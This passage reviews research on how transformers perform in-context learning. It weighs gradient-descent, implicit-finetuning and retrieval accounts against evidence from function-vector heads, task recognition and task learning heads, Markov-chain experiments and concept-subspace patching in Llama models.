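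Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, point out that a transformer's ability to implement an algorithm doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding that, for linear regression, the model at the optimum performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before applying it. This makes the gradient descent construction relevant to trained models, but only to those trained on regression.

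### Why the result may not extend to language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe in-context learning in GPT models as implicit finetuning, with attention to the demonstrations acting like an update to the model itself. They report that in-context learning behaves much like ordinary finetuning. Their claim is broader than that of von Oswald and colleagues, in whose construction the gradient step updates only a small linear model implicit in the activations.

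In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the evidence for implicit finetuning using 1.3-billion-parameter models. They used cosine similarity to compare how demonstrations and finetuning change the attention output. Across five datasets, the similarity was between 0.04 and 0.17 for the trained model and between 0.04 and 0.18 for an untrained one, which can't learn in context. They also showed that the normalization in the original measure can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

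These results remove much, but not all, of the support for implicit finetuning. On a corrected measure based on attention weights, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on three of the five datasets; the largest gap was 0.31 versus 0.05.

A more basic problem is that finetuning changes each layer using gradients from later layers, while in a forward pass a layer receives information only from earlier ones. When Deutch and colleagues altered gradient descent to follow this order, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

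Shen and colleagues object that the regression models were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. They also calculate that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices to be zero, far more than in the real model. The objection about training is stronger. The number of zeros is weak evidence because expressing the residual stream in different coordinates would fill the matrices with non-zero entries without changing the computation.

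They also point out that a gradient step on a batch of examples doesn't depend on their order, while a language model's answers do. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, but it counts equally against exact Bayesian retrieval, because if the demonstrations are independent examples of a task, multiplying their probabilities in a different order gives the same posterior.

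Finally, Shen and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-7B on the same demonstrations they gave it in prompts. The two methods produced noticeably different output probabilities, even when only one layer's value matrix was finetuned. With eight examples, finetuning reached 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on film-review sentiment, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. In-context learning did comparably well with far fewer examples. Demonstrations therefore don't seem to act like ordinary finetuning, but Shen and colleagues couldn't test every possible set of weights, so the model could still fit a small implicit function in weights they didn't test.

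### Do function vectors imply retrieval?

The argument from function vectors to retrieval has three steps:

1. A vector of a few thousand numbers can replace the demonstrations.
2. A vector that small can't hold everything the task requires, such as a list of the world's capitals.
3. The knowledge must therefore be in the weights, and the demonstrations only select it.

The argument is sound for capitals. A model can't work out the capital of Peru from those of France and Japan, so on either account the answer has to come from pretraining. The conclusion is harder to extend to other tasks.

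The second step fails when the function has few parameters. A linear function of 20 inputs has 20 coefficients, which fit easily into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The small transformers that Yang, Lin and colleagues trained on y = w · x developed task vectors even though each prompt had its own hidden weights w, so those vectors must contain something the model estimated from the prompt. Hendel and colleagues' two-stage account is compatible with both retrieval and optimization, because its first stage could either select θ or fit it.

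Most tasks in function vector research also favour retrieval. Capitals, antonyms and translations all depend on knowledge from pretraining, and Todd and colleagues' main results include only queries that the model answers correctly when given demonstrations. Off-by-one addition is less familiar, but a model could combine two operations it already knows, addition and moving up by one.

The shuffled prompts used to select FV heads don't isolate task identity either. Shuffling removes the correct pairing of inputs and labels, which a model would need both to recognize the antonym task and to fit a new function. It also adds misleading pairs such as "hot → small". A head with a high FV score could therefore carry the identity of a known task, the result of fitting, or a signal that counteracts the wrong pairs.

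### Heads for recognizing labels and heads for choosing among them

Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for separate heads behind task recognition and task learning, two parts of in-context learning that Pan and colleagues distinguished. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible labels, and task learning means working out which label goes with which input. Recognition in this sense is narrower than retrieval, because a model could limit its answer to "positive" or "negative" without having selected a way to classify a review.

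Each score uses a head's output a at the final token. Let u_y be the unembedding vector of label y, and let y\* be the correct label:

TR(a) = ‖Proj(a)‖

TL(a) = mean_{y ≠ y\*} [a · (u_{y\*} − u_y)] / TR(a)

Proj(a) is the part of a head's output that lies in the subspace spanned by the label vectors. A task recognition (TR) head writes strongly into this subspace, and a task learning (TL) head favours the correct label over the others.

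In a made-up three-dimensional example, "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct. A head that writes (3, 3, 1) raises both labels equally, so its TR score is √18 ≈ 4.2 and its TL score is 0. A head that writes (0.4, 0.1, 2) has a TR score of about 0.41 and a TL score of 0.3/0.41 ≈ 0.73.

The TL score is a ratio, so a head that barely affects the answer can rank high, as the example shows. The TR score ignores sign, so a head that wrote (−3, −3, 1) would suppress both labels and still get 4.2. Both scores measure only direct effects on the logits, whereas function vectors work largely through later layers.

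The main experiments used Llama 3 8B with eight demonstrations on seven classification datasets. The table summarizes the effects of removing the top 3% of each kind of head, and of adding their outputs to prompts without demonstrations.

| Test | TR heads | TL heads |
|---|---|---|
| Where they attend | More to the demonstrated labels | More to the query |
| Removal: answers that are one of the labels | Fall from nearly 100% to about 20% | Fall by about 10% |
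| Removal: accuracy | Collapses | Falls by about 30% |
| Removal with scrambled letters in the demonstrated texts | Still severe | Little effect |
| Removal with arbitrary tokens as labels | Little effect | Similar to before |
| Adding outputs, classification | Restores few-shot accuracy | Helps less |
| Adding outputs, writing a positive or negative review | Helps less | Helps most |

The removal results are good evidence that the scores separate two contributions to classification. The steering result also supports retrieval. If promoting the right label set restores few-shot accuracy, the model must already be able to judge a review and mainly lack the signal to answer with those labels.

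The tests with arbitrary labels are harder to interpret. Removing TR heads hardly matters when the labels are "0" and "1", even though TR heads overlap substantially between datasets with different labels. These heads may be useful mainly for familiar label words, with other heads handling arbitrary ones. TL heads still matter when the labels are arbitrary, which is the better evidence that some heads support a mapping learned from the prompt.

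Induction heads resemble TR heads. The top 10% of induction heads rank, on average, in about the top 20% by TR score but only the top 50% by TL score, the same as random heads would. Removing induction heads also made the model give answers outside the label set. This may also explain the large losses that Crosbie and Shutova reported, since the answers in all their tasks were labels from the prompt.

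FV heads don't fit neatly into either category. Like TR heads, they attend to the demonstrated outputs. But they are selected for restoring the right answer on shuffled prompts, where the label set is already visible, which is closer to task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue associate FV heads with task recognition, citing a strong overlap between induction heads and FV heads in Yin and Steinhardt's work, although the top-ranked induction and FV heads in that work hardly overlap.

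The categories also depend on a fixed set of labels. The antonym task has no small set of answers, so it has no obvious label subspace to measure. A single FV head could narrow the kind of answer on one task and help choose the exact answer on another.

### Circuits that depend on the diversity of training tasks

Researchers can control exactly which tasks a small model has seen. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states. The next state in a Markov chain depends only on the current one, so a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities describes the whole chain.

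A model can predict the next state by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and using that chain's stored probabilities. This is retrieval, and it works with short sequences. The model can instead count what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires longer sequences but also works for new chains.

The models learned to retrieve when trained on fewer than about 94 chains and to count when trained on more. Further training eventually turned the counting models back to retrieval unless the number of chains exceeded an estimated 7,000. The 94-chain threshold depends on which circuit forms faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, and rose tenfold when they supplied the identity of the chain.

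An induction head does the counting by averaging the states it attends to. Retrieval uses a different circuit, which forms a task vector φ:

φ = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

π = ψ(s_n, φ)

Here λ encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and ψ computes the prediction π from the current state s_n and the average of these codes. When Gibson and colleagues patched φ from one chain's sequence into another's, the predictions followed the chain that φ came from. Linear decoders suggested that φ encodes the probability of each known chain, as Bayesian retrieval would require, rather than the transition probabilities.

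The same kind of circuit can also generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could only average pairs and decode the result, and could not form an induction head. When φ had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in the transition table, and the training chains were diverse enough, the network predicted new chains about as well as counting did. So a model can use a task vector without retrieving a known task.

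Neither circuit performs gradient descent. Counting fits a new transition table to the sequence without gradient steps, so evidence against gradient descent doesn't by itself favour retrieval. In the two-layer model, induction handles the new tasks and the task vector handles the familiar ones, which is almost the reverse of what one might expect from the language-model ablations. The greater importance of FV heads in language models could partly reflect how familiar the test tasks are, though a two-layer model is only a rough guide to a large one.

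### Fitting within a concept subspace

A language model may also have learned a whole family of related tasks without having stored each one. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models this with a linear function whose weights are w = Uβ. The matrix U defines an r-dimensional subspace, where r is much smaller than the input dimension d. If a model has learned U in training, it needs to estimate only the r numbers in β from the prompt.

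Retrieval and optimization can coincide in this model. Tang and colleagues use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. For M demonstrations, it estimates

β̂ = (ZᵀZ + MλI)⁻¹ Zᵀy

where each row of Z gives an input's coordinates in the subspace and y lists the outputs. If β has a standard normal prior and the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance σ², then this estimate with λ = σ²/M is exactly the mean of the Bayesian posterior. In that case, no test of the model's predictions could distinguish Bayesian inference over a family of tasks from fitting by ridge regression.

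Tang and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as country to capital. The model scored 66.0% with 12 consistent demonstrations and 40.0% on the baseline, which they describe as corrupted prompts in one place and as zero-shot in another. They patched the final-token state at layer 30 from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. Patching the whole state gave a score of 65.5%, patching only a 73-dimensional subspace gave 60.5%, and patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

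Patching the subspace also switched the model to a different relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with about 3% or less for a random subspace or one from an unrelated task. The effect therefore depends on the particular directions and can't be due only to the size of the patch.

However, layer 30 is very close to the end of this 32-layer model, and both prompts in the first experiment contain the same query, so the patched state could carry the answer rather than the task. Recovery was near zero in layers 0 to 14 and rose steeply only after layer 21, whereas function vectors work best in early and middle layers and lose their effect in late ones. This pattern fits a patched answer better than a patched task. Tang and colleagues show that a small subspace carries most of what the model needs at that point, but they don't show that the model estimated β from the demonstrations. Patching states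 from prompts with different queries would be a better test.

### What would separate the accounts

The clearest test would use tasks the model can't have learned in pretraining, with new queries that require it to generalize. Randomly chosen numerical rules would work if they lay outside the family the model already knows, like y = 5x in the earlier example. Researchers could then select FV heads on those tasks and check whether they match the heads selected for capitals and antonyms. If a vector from those heads made the model apply the new rule to new queries, FV heads would have to do more than retrieve known tasks.

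Decoding the vector would help show whether it encodes probabilities over known tasks or the parameters of a fitted function, as in the Markov chain experiments. Adding demonstrations could also help, because retrieval should stop improving once the task is clear, while fitting should keep improving until the demonstrations determine all the function's parameters. This evidence is weaker, because similar known tasks can also take many demonstrations to tell apart.

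Both accounts may hold, even within one prompt. With Gao and Gao's invented labels, for example, a model can learn during pretraining to recognize the two classes, but it can learn which class is "foo" only from the demonstrations.
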